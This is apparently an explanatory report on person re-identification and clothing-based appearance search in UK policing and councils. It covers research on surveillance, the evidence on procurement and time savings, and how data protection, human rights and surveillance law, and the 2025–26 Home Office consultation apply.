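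One objection is that many uses of pictures of people are harmless. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance as "gathering, extracting, or attending to data connectable to other persons", a definition that could include a car braking for a pedestrian. Tomasi gives more difficult cases in his letter. His group had also worked on diagnosing an eye disease in premature babies and on tracking hands to interpret American Sign Language. Both projects extract data about parts of the body, so they would fall into the study's categories.

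The word list is even less selective than the definition, since it includes "hand", "face", "man", "office" and "recommend". A patent could therefore be counted as a surveillance patent because it contains the phrase "on the other hand" or refers to the faces of a three-dimensional model. Many American software patents also carry a copyright notice that mentions the Patent and Trademark Office. The researchers inspected ten patents for each word and removed unreliable words such as "store", but they give no error rate for the list as a whole.

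A paper is also linked to surveillance if just one patent citing it matches, and about half of all the patents matched. If each patent had an independent 50% chance of matching, a paper cited by three patents would have an 87.5% chance of being linked.

Birhane rejects the view that only a small part of the field is harmful, and told Trinity College Dublin that the study found "pervasive and normalised surveillance". Kalluri and colleagues argue that harmless-looking research often supplies the techniques for surveillance, and that researchers obscure this by calling people "objects". One paper on classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but the labels in its first figure include "person sitting". Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues support part of this argument, since their networks could match people after training on objects that did not include people.

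That makes it hard to separate surveillance research from the rest of computer vision, but it does not make a sign-language program surveillance. The 90% figure is better read as the share of sampled papers that deal with people or the places they use. CSET's 5.5% is closer to the share with a direct surveillance use, though it leaves out general techniques that surveillance systems need.

A narrower definition could cover only technologies that help somebody identify or follow people without their consent. It would usually include re-ID in a public place and would exclude a sign-language program on the user's own phone.

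The size of the fivefold increase is also uncertain, but the papers' titles give some independent evidence of a change. Typical title words shifted from words like "edge" and "surfaces" in the 1990s to "person" and "action" in the 2010s.

### Research ties between Britain and China

In the six surveillance tasks, British researchers worked with colleagues in China more often than with those in any other foreign country. Of the 751 British papers that Acharya and colleagues counted, 207 also had an author at a Chinese institution, almost twice as many as had one at an American institution. The same 207 papers made up a much smaller share of China's total, about 3%. Acharya and colleagues did not report how many of the 207 were about re-ID.

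Harvey lists a 2018 paper that used the Duke footage, by researchers at University College London and China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university. Its title, *Unsupervised Multi-Object Detection for Video Surveillance Using Memory-Based Recurrent Attention Networks*, gives surveillance as the purpose, but the paper is about detection rather than matching people across cameras.

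Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University, which the University of Liverpool and Xi'an Jiaotong University founded in Suzhou, works on re-ID. Its *Intelligent cameras wired to keep us safe* (2019) describes a network that locates a person in a picture and learns to ignore differences in lighting and pose. Jimin Xiao, the researcher who gave the example of airport cameras spotting a known terrorist, says the aim is public security. He lists identity-card photos among the images such a system could compare. A match with one of those would immediately give the person's name.

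The research group's grants came from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and a science programme in Jiangsu province. The article mentions no staff or money from Liverpool, so the university's name is not evidence that Liverpool took part.

None of these ties shows that a Chinese police system uses British research. A joint paper may come from a large formal project or from one doctoral student with a place at two universities. Once a method is published, a company can use it without a British partner, just as Chinese companies could download the Duke footage without an American one. A contract, tender or product manual that named the method would be much better evidence of deployment. But researchers who work together also exchange skills and unpublished code, so a military university can gain more from a partnership than the joint paper contains.

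## Use by police, transport operators and councils in the United Kingdom

Cumbria Constabulary, the police force for a largely rural county in north-west England, uses BriefCam, a video analysis program sold by Milestone Systems, for appearance search. *CCTV analytical capability is helping police catch criminals and safeguard the vulnerable*, the force's unusually detailed account, lists what the software records about each person: male or female, adult or child, the colour and length of their upper and lower clothing, any hat, face covering or backpack, and whether they are carrying anything. An officer can filter hours of footage for, say, an adult male in a blue long-sleeved top with a backpack and no hat.

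The force says that the software records no other human or identifying attributes, such as hair colour, skin colour or gait. But its list also includes estimates of height and walking speed. Height is a bodily trait, although an estimate from a street camera would rarely single anyone out.

BriefCam also sells re-ID, which starts from a picture and links one sighting to the next, unlike these filters. BriefCam's *Pinpointing suspects in video with appearance similarity* advertises it to police as "suspect matching". On its web page about the camera system, Cumbria Constabulary says that it searches footage for "an image or description" and that the user confirms any match to an image. The force therefore certainly uses appearance search and plausibly uses re-ID from a picture, but it doesn't say how its image search works.

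Cumbria's police force uses BriefCam software to search a network of 125 cameras that the force owns. Control room staff and 53 specially trained officers can use the software. BriefCam also offers facial recognition, which the force says it is not using "at this stage" and would assess separately first.

The second confirmed user is Police Scotland, which began a three-month BriefCam pilot in Aberdeen on 14 September 2026. Police Scotland's consultation page (2024), updated that month, says the pilot covers about 100 cameras in the city centre and three other districts. Officers can search live or recorded footage. If an officer enters "red jacket and black trousers", the software shows every instance it finds, according to Police Scotland's *Enhanced CCTV survey*. Neither the police nor the council can switch on the facial recognition. The pilot ends on 14 December, after which senior officers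 and the Scottish Police Authority will consider a national rollout.

### What other forces have bought

A purchase is weaker evidence of use than a force's own account. West Yorkshire Police's *AI CCTV Analytic Software and Associated Hardware* (2025), a contract notice, records a £117,899 deal for software that makes footage searchable by "events, certain clothing and other descriptive factors". The contract began in January 2026 with at least five users and can run until 2030. The notice doesn't name the product, but BriefCam is a reasonable guess because the supplier, Bedroq, is BriefCam's partner in Cumbria. The Police & Crime Commissioner for Merseyside's *Provision of the Supply and Installation of a BriefCam Investigator* (2026) names BriefCam and sets a three-year term with two optional extra years. Neither notice shows whether officers have started searching for people with the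 software.

SCC, an IT supplier, announced that it would deploy video analysis software across more than 40 British police forces. A notice on Contracts Finder (2018), apparently for the same deal, lists Nottinghamshire Police as the buyer, SCC and Kinesense as the suppliers, and £1 as the total value. The nominal price suggests that forces could order under the agreement but did not have to, so the 40 may have been only potential customers. It is not known how many forces bought anything or searched by clothing.

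### Products known only from advertising

SeeQuestor, a British company, sold software that detects every face and person in recorded footage and indexes them for searching. Its award entry, published by Counter Terror Business, describes the product as designed in consultation with "leading British Police teams". UKRI's *SBRI* lists government research funding for a SeeQuestor project on analysing rail security footage. In 2019 the company added live tracking, according to ADS's *SeeQuestor REAL TIME launched at Security & Policing 2019* (2019).

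There seems to be no contract notice, impact assessment or police statement confirming that British Transport Police, which would be the obvious customer because it polices the railways, used SeeQuestor to search for people. The force has confirmed that it uses face matching. Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026) describes a first deployment at London Bridge station on 11 February 2026, and the force extended the trial to the Underground in August. There is even less on record about the companies that run trains and stations.

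Ipsotek's "tag and track" came closer to continuous re-ID. An operator would mark a person on one camera and the system would follow them across the others. The trade article *Ipsotek developed tag and track in partnership with Kingston University* reports that it could locate any tagged person at any time and that it won an industry prize for CCTV system of the year. No British public body seems to have documented using it. The claim that it could locate any tagged person at any time is not credible, because current systems often fail on unfamiliar cameras.

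Vision Semantics, a company that grew out of Queen Mary University of London, sells a product called Re-ID. The university's *New technology helps re-identify people in videos* says that police forces use it internationally, and gives two examples. In the United States, the software took four days to process five months of footage from more than 30 cameras. In Australia, it processed 21,000 hours of footage in 30 hours and helped to solve a murder. The university names no British force. It says that the software re-identifies people more accurately than highly trained experts, but describes no test to support this.

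### Forces that decline to say

Several forces gave widely different answers to the same questions about BriefCam and similar tools. North Yorkshire Police answered no to all of them. The Police Service of Northern Ireland, in *Use of BriefCam and AI-Based Video Analytics*, refused to confirm or deny anything, saying that an answer could expose police tactics. Police in Cumbria and Scotland have told the public what their software searches for, which makes it hard to argue that naming a product is always dangerous. The Northern Irish force does face a more serious terrorist threat, which it cites in its reply.

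In its *Freedom of Information Response* (2025), sent in December, Police Scotland listed BriefCam among five tools in use or on trial, but would neither confirm nor deny any others. A force missing from the public record may therefore be using appearance search, and no complete national list seems to exist. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *The use of overt surveillance camera systems in public places* (2023) reports on a June 2022 survey of all 43 territorial forces in England and Wales, but that survey predates most of the purchases described here.

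### How a burglary became a route

On 14 April 2024 a burglar took a bank card and clothing, including a black fleece with a rip near the armpit, from an address in Montague Street, Barrow. Somebody then used the card at a newsagent's, and CCTV showed that person wearing a black fleece. A card payment has a time and a place, so detectives can work backwards and forwards from it.

Next, officers needed footage. Cumbria's account mentions 36 hours from 12 cameras, but not how officers gathered it. When cameras belong to different shops and householders, an officer has to find them, ask each owner for the recording, and copy it before the machine overwrites it. The officer also has to check each recorder's clock. If the shop's clock runs four minutes fast, the suspect may appear to reach a corner before leaving the shop. Recorders also store video in different formats, so SeeQuestor's product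 began by converting everything to one standard format.

BriefCam then indexed the 36 hours of footage and found the suspect by his clothing "in numerous places in a matter of minutes". Black fleeces are common, and street cameras would seldom show a small rip, so someone still had to judge whether the pictures showed the same man. Investigators can reconstruct a route by putting the accepted sightings in time order and checking the distances between cameras against walking speed. In its guidance, the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, says investigators can use CCTV to establish entry and exit routes and a timeline. It also says the Forensic Science Regulator has set quality standards for recovering and processing the footage.

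When police arrested Gerard McBlain, they recovered the fleece, with the rip in the right place. The rip tied him to the burglary far more firmly than a match on clothing colour could. The force doesn't say how officers learned his name. He pleaded guilty to burglary and fraud and was sentenced to more than two years, so no court had to decide whether every sighting on the route was him.

At a trial, the prosecution would rely on the original recordings, their corrected times and a witness who could explain how the police obtained them. The software's label "black long-sleeved top" would add little, since the jury could see the top. The defence would have more reason to ask about the pictures that the software or the officer had not selected. Those pictures could matter a great deal if they showed another man in a black fleece leaving Montague Street five minutes later.

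### Gaps between owners

Because Cumbria owned its network, it didn't have to obtain the footage from another organisation, a step that other forces can't avoid. In a 2025 reply about cameras in Aberdeen, Police Scotland said that it owned no fixed CCTV sites. If the person in the red jacket walks down a street with council cameras, through a shopping centre and into a railway station, three organisations hold the recordings. A search of the council's index can follow the person only as far as the shopping centre door, and continuing it requires the next owner's footage. Following the person live would require access to all three systems at once.

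Shared control rooms close some of these gaps. In Aberdeen, police and council staff jointly run the city's 100 or so public cameras, day and night, from the council's headquarters, so one search covers them all. In Cumbria, officers on patrol could soon use the system on their phones and laptops, according to Gibbons in *Cumbria's AI-enabled CCTV saving lives and thousands of police hours*. They could then search for themselves instead of asking the control room.

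Private cameras are harder to include. Cumbria runs a register on Fusus, a platform from the American company Axon, where residents and businesses can list their cameras and doorbells. Officers can use the register to find out whom to ask for footage, which can save hours when a recorder is about to overwrite it. Registering a camera doesn't in itself add its recordings to the BriefCam index.

Cloud storage could make it easier to search separately owned cameras together. If a shop's recordings sit on a supplier's servers, the owner can share them in minutes without an officer visiting, and the supplier could in principle build one index from many customers' cameras. Permissions and contracts would then limit tracking more than cables and incompatible recorders would. There seems to be no public record of a British force searching separately owned cameras by clothing in this way. The networks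 known to have appearance search, in Cumbria and Aberdeen, have about 225 cameras in total, a tiny fraction of the number nationwide.

### Council cameras with several functions

Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (August 2026) reported that two councils in northern England had live facial recognition enabled, North Tyneside on 193 cameras and Preston on 130. Neither had consulted the public first.

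The two councils use the function differently. North Tyneside compares faces from all 193 cameras, many of them in housing blocks, with watchlists, and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. Preston says its only watchlist is on one indoor camera at a council advice centre and contains people banned from the town hall. That would leave its other 129 cameras with the function enabled but no watchlist. Lancashire Police can view Preston's live pictures during an investigation.

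These cameras have facial recognition, and their manufacturers also advertise detection of weapons, trespass and "aggressive behaviour". Buyers choose which functions to switch on. Liberty Investigates does not mention search by clothing, but it cites a council document stating that one purpose of the North Tyneside cameras is to "track suspicious persons and activity". This could mean following someone from camera to camera or only within one camera's view. Person search is therefore possible in North Tyneside but unconfirmed, and there is no evidence either way for Preston.

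Councils are not always clear about which functions their cameras use. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire councils told Comparitech that they used facial recognition, but later told Liberty Investigates that they did not. A count of cameras "with AI" is not very informative unless it also lists the functions in use.

Other councils have kept the functions off. Falkirk switched off facial recognition in its new cameras over legal and ethical concerns, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish local authority switches off facial recognition citing legal, ethical concerns*. Carmarthenshire County Council's *Corporate CCTV Policy* (2026) bars all AI-based analysis, which would include clothing search. A council can reverse such a policy without replacing its cameras, though Carmarthenshire would first need an impact assessment, an ethical review and a senior officer's approval.

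### Chinese-made cameras

Many British public bodies bought their cameras from Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese manufacturers that are among the largest in the world. When the campaign group Big Brother Watch sent freedom of information requests for a 2022 report, most of the councils that answered had equipment from one or both. Critics object that the Chinese state might gain access to the pictures or the networks behind them. They also argue that the companies supplied surveillance systems used against Uyghurs in Xinjiang and so should not receive British public money.

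In November 2022 the Cabinet Office minister Oliver Dowden told Parliament that departments must stop installing surveillance equipment on sensitive sites if its maker was subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which requires companies to assist state intelligence work. Departments also had to keep such equipment off their core networks and consider removing what they already had. In June 2023 ministers promised a timetable for removing it from sensitive central government sites. The measures still allowed councils and police forces to keep such cameras on ordinary streets.

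The restrictions have little effect on appearance search. Programs such as BriefCam analyse footage after it is recorded, so a force that replaced every Hikvision camera with a European one could still search for people in red jackets as before.

### Hours saved and cases solved

Police justify appearance search mainly by the time it saves. Cumbria's CCTV manager, Andy Petty, gives an example in which the software analysed 250 hours of footage in less than two hours and returned more than 450,000 searchable objects. *Boosting Investigation Efficiency for Cumbria Police* (Arroyo, 2024), a blog post by the software's maker, BriefCam, describes a kidnapping with 1,200 hours of relevant video in which officers identified the suspect in under an hour. At the June 2026 launch of PoliceAI, a national centre for AI in policing, the government cited another kidnapping, in which a three-hour review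 of 800 hours of footage led to an early guilty plea. Neighbourhood Watch reproduces the announcement, which doesn't name the software.

Such comparisons show the largest savings when they assume that staff would otherwise watch every minute at normal speed. Petty's comparison is more realistic, since he says the 250 hours of footage would previously have taken at least four days to review. That is 32 hours for one person working eight hours a day, so staff must already have been skipping or speeding through much of the footage. Reviewing it in two hours is then about 16 times faster, not 125 times. The saving is still large, and in a search for a missing child it could matter more than money.

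Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* gives a lower estimate, reporting that a search tool being tested by two forces speeds up video searches by 60%. The figures may differ because some cover only the software's running time and others include the officer's review. None seems to include the days an officer may spend collecting recordings, which the software can't shorten. Even if only one in a thousand of 450,000 objects fits the description, an officer still has 450 to review.

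It is also unclear whether the time saved covers the cost. In BriefCam's *Video Analytics for Law Enforcement*, Chief Superintendent Carl Patrick of Cumbria says that the system paid for itself within two months in time saved, but that depends on how the force valued its hours. At a hypothetical £30 an hour, West Yorkshire would have to save about 3,900 hours to recover its contract price.

Better evidence should come from an evaluation of three forces that the College of Policing began with the consultancy Crest Advisory in January 2026. *Evaluation of object recognition software in policing* (College of Policing, 2026) describes plans to measure costs, including the time needed to load footage, as well as savings and effects on investigations. The evaluation was due to finish in April, but no results seem to have been published.

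The public evidence on cases solved consists of a few successes chosen by the police, the government and the manufacturer. In its *Freedom of Information Request* (2024), Cumbria Constabulary said it had used the system more than 500 times, but refused to provide case summaries because it had no central record of them and compiling one would take at least 40 hours. Without such a record, the force cannot readily say how many searches found the right person, how many found nobody, or, most importantly for critics, how many led officers to pursue the wrong person.

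Critics also worry about function creep, the gradual extension of a system beyond its original purpose. In one documented case, Police Scotland and Aberdeen City Council bought BriefCam together in 2020, and the council used it to monitor traffic, measure journey times and count pedestrians. Four years later, the police proposed using it to search for people.

Police Scotland did consult the public first. Its survey in spring 2024 drew 1,369 responses, about a tenth of them from current or former police staff. About 52% of respondents said they would feel safer knowing that the police could use the technology locally, 23% said they would never feel safer, and 84% wanted clear guidelines. People chose whether to respond, so the figures may not represent opinion in Aberdeen. Respondents also could not have read a finished impact assessment. In its *Freedom of Information Response* (2025) of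 15 May, a year after the survey closed, Police Scotland described the assessments and contract information as drafts and refused to release them.

In *From ambivalence to assurance*, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner says Police Scotland should adopt live facial recognition, but argues that Scotland's 2011 strategy for public cameras is too old to deal with products such as BriefCam. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) reports on a study that mapped 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development across criminal justice in England and Wales. The study found a widening gap between ambition and accountability.

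## How UK law treats searches by clothing and appearance

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with searching footage for a person by their clothes. When a police force such as Cumbria's looks for a man in a black fleece, it relies on its general common law power to prevent and detect crime. Data protection, human rights and equality law limit these searches. How strict the limits are depends largely on whether the embedding of a clothed body is biometric data.

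### Jackets, bodies and gaits

Section 205 of the Data Protection Act 2018 defines biometric data as "personal data resulting from specific technical processing". The data must relate to someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics" and allow or confirm that person's "unique identification". The Act gives facial images and fingerprints as examples.

An embedding clearly results from technical processing, and it is very likely to be personal data even when nobody knows the person's name. When Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over live facial recognition, the High Court held in 2019 that the face data of passers-by was personal data because it singled each of them out from everybody else. A re-ID system also has to tell each passer-by from the others.

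Clothing is not biometric, even when it is as distinctive as the ripped fleece in the Barrow burglary, because it is not a characteristic of a person's body or behaviour. A search that only filters footage by "red jacket" and "rucksack" therefore falls outside the definition.

Body shape is a physical characteristic, but it probably does not allow unique identification, because so many people share a height and build. When people change their clothes and the software has to rely on their bodies, even the best systems put the wrong person first in about a quarter of searches on a fairly easy test. This error rate does not settle the question, because the Act sets no accuracy threshold, and a face is still biometric when the camera is poor.

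In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the Home Office (2025) treats gait, which is behavioural, as biometric, and names the way people walk as a unique characteristic that could identify a stranger. Jonathan Hall KC, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, is less sure where the boundary lies. In his *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), he accepts that new kinds of analysis may come to identify people uniquely, which would put them in the same category as fingerprints and DNA, but adds that one could distinguish fixed features of the body from things like behavioural tics. Gait could fall into either group, since a person's walk changes with a sprained ankle or a heavy bag.

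Re-ID is the hardest case because the network processes the whole picture. The embedding of the person in the red jacket reflects the jacket, but also the person's outline, hair and perhaps face, and no one can isolate the numbers that represent only the clothing. A police force could argue that such an embedding mostly reflects clothing and is useless once the person changes clothes. A claimant could answer that it partly reflects the body and that the police use it to pick out one person. No British court seems to have decided between these arguments.

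Nguyen and colleagues, who found that their object-search networks also matched people, doubt that European Union law on biometric data covers such systems. Their analysis has no legal force in Britain, but it is relevant because the British definition of biometric data comes from EU legislation and uses almost the same words.

On balance, a clothing filter is not biometric, but a gait search or a system built to recognise people in different clothes probably is. It is unclear whether ordinary short-term re-ID is biometric. A supplier's label does not settle whether a system is biometric. Cumbria's software records height, walking speed, and whether someone is male or female, which describe the person rather than the clothes.

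Scotland also defines biometric data more broadly for policing. Under the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020, information about someone's physical or behavioural characteristics qualifies even if it could establish their identity only when combined with other information. Body shape plus a bank card payment might well meet that test, so the appearance search pilot in Aberdeen is more likely to involve biometric data under the Scottish Act than under the UK-wide one.

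### What the police have to justify

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act governs how the police process personal data to deal with crime. Every search must be lawful, fair and necessary for a police task. Police forces may not collect more data than they need or keep it longer than necessary, and they must assess the risks beforehand if those risks are likely to be high.

Stricter rules apply to what the Act calls sensitive processing, which includes using biometric data to identify someone uniquely. Without the person's consent, the force must show that the processing is strictly necessary, meet one of a list of further conditions and have a written policy in place. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the Act. According to its *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the police must show, among other things, that no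 less intrusive method would achieve the same result.

The difference matters most for people who are not suspects. If the embeddings are biometric, the police would probably have to show strict necessity for all 80,000 tracks in the forty-camera example, not just for the picture of the person in the red jacket. In Bridges's case, the High Court held that live facial recognition involved sensitive processing even for passers-by who matched nobody, because the system had to distinguish each of them to make the comparison. A force could justify searching an hour of footage from ten cameras much more easily than a week of footage from a whole city.

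A clothing search can also fall under the stricter rules without being biometric, because those rules cover personal data that reveals someone's religious beliefs, political opinions or ethnic origin. A search for "red jacket" normally reveals none of these, but a search for a turban, a hijab or a T-shirt with a party's slogan may. The rules that apply to the same software can therefore change from one query to the next.

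Police forces and councils in England and Wales must also have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice. The code covers appearance search because the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 defines a surveillance camera system to include equipment that stores, processes or checks the images. But the code is fairly weak, since breaching it is not unlawful in itself, although a court can take the breach into account.

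### The Bridges judgment and other tools

South Wales Police used live facial recognition in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. Bridges was present both times. He lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour on three points.

The main issue concerned Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life. The police may interfere with this right only in accordance with the law, which means the rules must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The court found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

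The judges required more precise rules than ordinary photography would need because the technology was new, the data was sensitive, the processing was automatic, and the system processed images of large numbers of people, nearly all of no interest to the police. Appearance search shares at least three of these features. Whether its data is also sensitive depends on the unsettled question of whether it counts as biometric. In Cardiff, the system deleted the face data of people who did not match almost immediately, which counted in the police's favour. Appearance search lacks this safeguard because a re-ID index has to keep everyone's data.

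A force that wants to follow the judgment should therefore also have written rules for appearance search. There is no watchlist, so the rules should instead cover whose picture or description an officer may search for, on which cameras, and how far back. A policy that let any trained officer search any footage for any policing purpose would have much the same defect as the Cardiff policy.

The Court of Appeal also found that South Wales Police had broken the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. The force had not done enough to check whether its software was biased. The supplier had kept details of the training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not release the force from its duty.

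This part of the judgment applies most directly to clothing search, because the equality duty does not depend on biometric data. A force buying re-ID software has to ask whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups. The Iranian and Iraqi tests, in which a leading model found women much less often than men, are a specific reason to ask. A supplier's overall accuracy figure would not show such differences. There seem to be no published tests by skin tone, so a force would probably have to commission its own or require one in the contract.

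The court's third finding was that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, because it wrongly assumed that the rules satisfied Article 8.

The judgment also helps the police, because the court rejected Bridges's argument that the deployments were disproportionate. It considered the effect on him negligible, and held that this effect was no more serious just because thousands of other people had experienced it too. A force could make the same argument about 80,000 strangers whose embeddings are stored in an index but never viewed. The argument is weaker for a system that links sightings, because a map of someone's movements over an afternoon reveals much more than a single comparison that finds no match.

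Article 8 can apply to tracking without biometrics. In *Uzun v Germany* (2010), investigators had hidden a GPS receiver in a car used by a bombing suspect and his accomplice. The device recorded only where the car went, but the European Court of Human Rights held that collecting and using this information over about three months interfered with the suspect's private life. The court regarded GPS tracking as less intrusive than watching or listening to somebody, and found it justified in a case of attempted murder. A chain of camera sightings produces a similar record of movements and also includes images of the person.

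More recent cases have concerned faces. The same court ruled against Russia in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), after Moscow police used facial recognition to identify and find a man who had protested peacefully and alone on the metro. Liberty, the civil liberties organisation that represented Bridges, relies on the court's statement that live facial recognition needs "the highest level of justification" in its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026).

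In January 2026 the High Court heard Shaun Thompson's challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition. The technology had wrongly flagged Thompson, an anti-knife-crime volunteer. According to Big Brother Watch (2026), the Equality and Human Rights Commission intervened to argue that the force's use of the technology was incompatible with human rights. The case concerns a watchlist of faces, so it can affect clothing search only indirectly, through what the judges require of police policies in general.

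### Following someone without their knowledge

Covert surveillance has its own legislation, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA), with a separate Act for Scotland. Surveillance is covert if the police carry it out in a way calculated to keep the subject unaware that it is or may be happening. Covert surveillance counts as "directed surveillance" if it is for a specific investigation and likely to reveal private information about someone, unless officers are reacting to events as they happen. The police need not know who the person is, so an unnamed stranger in a red jacket has the same protection as a named suspect.

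A senior officer, normally a superintendent, can authorise directed surveillance if it is proportionate and necessary for a purpose such as detecting crime. A written authorisation usually lasts three months. A council in England or Wales also needs a magistrate's approval and, with a few exceptions, can use the power only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison.

Watching a town centre on cameras that are in plain view and marked by signs normally needs no authorisation, because it is not covert. The official code of practice under RIPA makes an exception for planned use of such cameras to watch a particular person who does not know about it. A record of that person's movements is private information, so the police should consider seeking an authorisation.

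If a shop reports a robbery and the control room follows a suspect in a red jacket live from camera to camera for ten minutes, officers need no authorisation because this is an immediate response. They also do not normally need one to search the afternoon's recordings the next day to find out where the suspect went. But if officers ask the control room to look out for the suspect all week and note the suspect's movements and meetings, they should seek an authorisation because they are planning to watch someone secretly.

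The rules fit less well when the software searches a long period of old footage. If the police hold a month of recordings from the forty cameras and search them for every appearance of one person, the result may be as detailed as a month of secret observation. But the cameras were in plain view, and nobody was targeting the person when they recorded. The code's treatment of CCTV evidence gathered after a crime suggests that such a search needs no authorisation. That made sense when one officer would have needed years to watch that much footage.

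Hall thinks the code too readily encourages officers to seek an authorisation before analysing information that anyone can find on the internet. Requiring a superintendent's signature for every search of recorded footage would similarly waste time in simple cases. A limit based on the length of time and the number of cameras would deal with the month-long search without delaying the search for a robber on the afternoon of the robbery.

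### "Object recognition"

The Home Office consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The department argued that the police already had a legal basis for facial recognition but that the rules were too scattered. A resident of Croydon who wanted to understand the cameras on their high street would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and detailed local policies.

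The consultation divided the technologies into three categories. Biometric technologies match features such as faces and fingerprints. Inferential technologies draw conclusions from people's movements, such as whether somebody pacing near a known suicide spot is in danger. Object recognition matches items such as hats, bags and vehicles, and the Home Office said it does not use biometric data. Its example was searching hundreds of hours of high street footage for a jacket's colour and style to trace the route of a person wanted for a violent offence.

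That is a fair description of appearance search, but the category does not fit it well, because the police in the example are using the jacket to find a person. A program that recognises only jackets could do this, as could a re-ID network that compares whole bodies, and an officer looking at the results might not know which the force had bought. If the law exempted object recognition, suppliers would have an incentive to describe body matching as clothing search.

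Question 3 asked whether a new law should apply to object recognition, meaning technology that can identify someone's clothing, belongings or vehicle. The rest of the consultation gave the subject less weight. When the Home Office set out which other technologies it would consider regulating, it named biometric and inferential ones but not object recognition. It made the same omission when it said that the police must always be able to show that their use of these technologies is necessary and proportionate. The accompanying *Options assessment* also leaves out object recognition. The drafting suggests that object recognition was an afterthought, although the department may simply have wanted a shorter phrase.

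The consultation excluded covert use because RIPA already covers it. Any new law would therefore apply to the search of the recordings after the robbery, while the week of secret observation would remain under RIPA.

### Whether the law should cover clothing

The Information Commissioner, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and Liberty all wanted the law to cover clothing search, though for different reasons.

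The ICO based its test on what the police are trying to do. If they use the technology to "identify or make decisions about particular people", they are processing personal data, whatever the software recognises. The ICO thought this could affect people significantly and that more specific rules would help. Its test usefully excludes a search for a stolen van when the police have no interest in the driver. It also avoids the question of whether an embedding describes the jacket or the body.

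Liberty accepted that object recognition does not process biometric data as facial recognition does, but was concerned about its power to track people. It compared clothing with number plates, which are not biometric but which police forces have analysed with an app to pick out "suspicious" journeys. The comparison works well for tracking but is weaker for identification, because a number plate is unique and linked to a registered keeper, while thousands of people may own the same red jacket. Searching by clothing is therefore less intrusive than searching by number plate when the match is right, but more likely to lead police to the wrong person.

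William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, proposed in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) that Parliament should regulate activities, including the identification and tracking of objects, rather than start with a list of technologies. Carrying out a listed activity would be an offence unless the organisation met the legal conditions, much as the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 treats the interception of messages. Organisations would need only to follow a code and accept audits for low-risk uses, but an independent regulator would have to approve high-risk uses in advance.

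Under a scheme like this, a one-hour search of ten cameras and a live search of a whole city could fall into different classes even if they used the same software. That would be a clear improvement on rules that depend on what the product is called, but it would be difficult to write definitions of risk and intrusiveness that an officer could apply on duty.

The respondents disagreed most about how much detail to put in the Act. Webster warned that a law written around particular technologies would quickly go out of date, and preferred to leave the detail to secondary legislation and codes. Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, also favoured primary legislation with detailed secondary rules. But the ICO pointed out that data protection law already consists of general principles that apply to any technology. A new law broad enough to cover everything might therefore add little. Hall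 urged caution about a single detailed law, and suggested that a regulator give new tools provisional permission and review it later. He feared that broad rules would stifle ordinary techniques or push officers into using computers away from the office.

Webster's structure could satisfy the ICO on clothing search if the codes were specific enough. A useful code would state how long a force may keep an index, how wide a first search may be, and what evidence besides similar clothing an officer needs before stopping somebody. The Act need not contain these rules, but it must cover clothing search, or the code will not apply to such searches.

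Other respondents concentrated on different technologies or on general safeguards. Big Brother Watch wanted the law to forbid facial recognition except in strictly defined circumstances, and to cover shops and other private users. It saw the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act as the minimum standard, and Liberty also took the Act as a model. However, the Act's strictest rules cover identifying people by comparing their bodies or behaviour with a reference database, and the examples in its preamble include body shape and gait but not clothes. A British law that followed it closely could therefore ban most live face matching but barely restrict appearance search.

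Privacy International (2026), a charity that campaigns on surveillance and data, found the proposed scope unclear and objected that it left out gait analysis. The consultation mentions identifying people by the way they walk, but its table of examples, which includes voices and irises, omits gait. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, wanted Parliament to write tests of necessity, serious harm, reasonable suspicion and scientific validity into the law. It also asked the government to pause the purchase of 40 live facial recognition vans until it had considered the responses. The police could easily meet a test of reasonable suspicion for the person in the red jacket, whom they suspect of a robbery, but could not meet it for anyone else in the gallery, so Parliament would have to decide whether the test applied to the search or to each person searched.

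The respondents also differed over which organisations the rules should cover. The Home Office had proposed to regulate only law enforcement bodies. Webster objected that the police own very few of the cameras they rely on, and that councils and companies could use equally intrusive systems under looser rules and then pass on the results. Police and council use would be hard to separate in Aberdeen, for example, where the two run the cameras together. Liberty wanted the rules to cover the public sector broadly, and private companies wherever their use of facial recognition led to contact with the police.

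### What the government decided

The Home Office missed its deadline to respond within 12 weeks of the consultation's close, and in July 2026 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told a House of Lords committee that ministers were still refining the framework, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. The Home Office published its response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), on 4 November.

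The government intends to create a statutory framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies", with specific powers and duties for the organisations that use them. It largely accepted Webster's argument about scope, since the framework will cover other public bodies as well as the police. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the rules will apply in England and Wales to law enforcement and some safeguarding work, and that the government will put them in the Police Reform Bill. The Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, but did not treat them as representative of the public.

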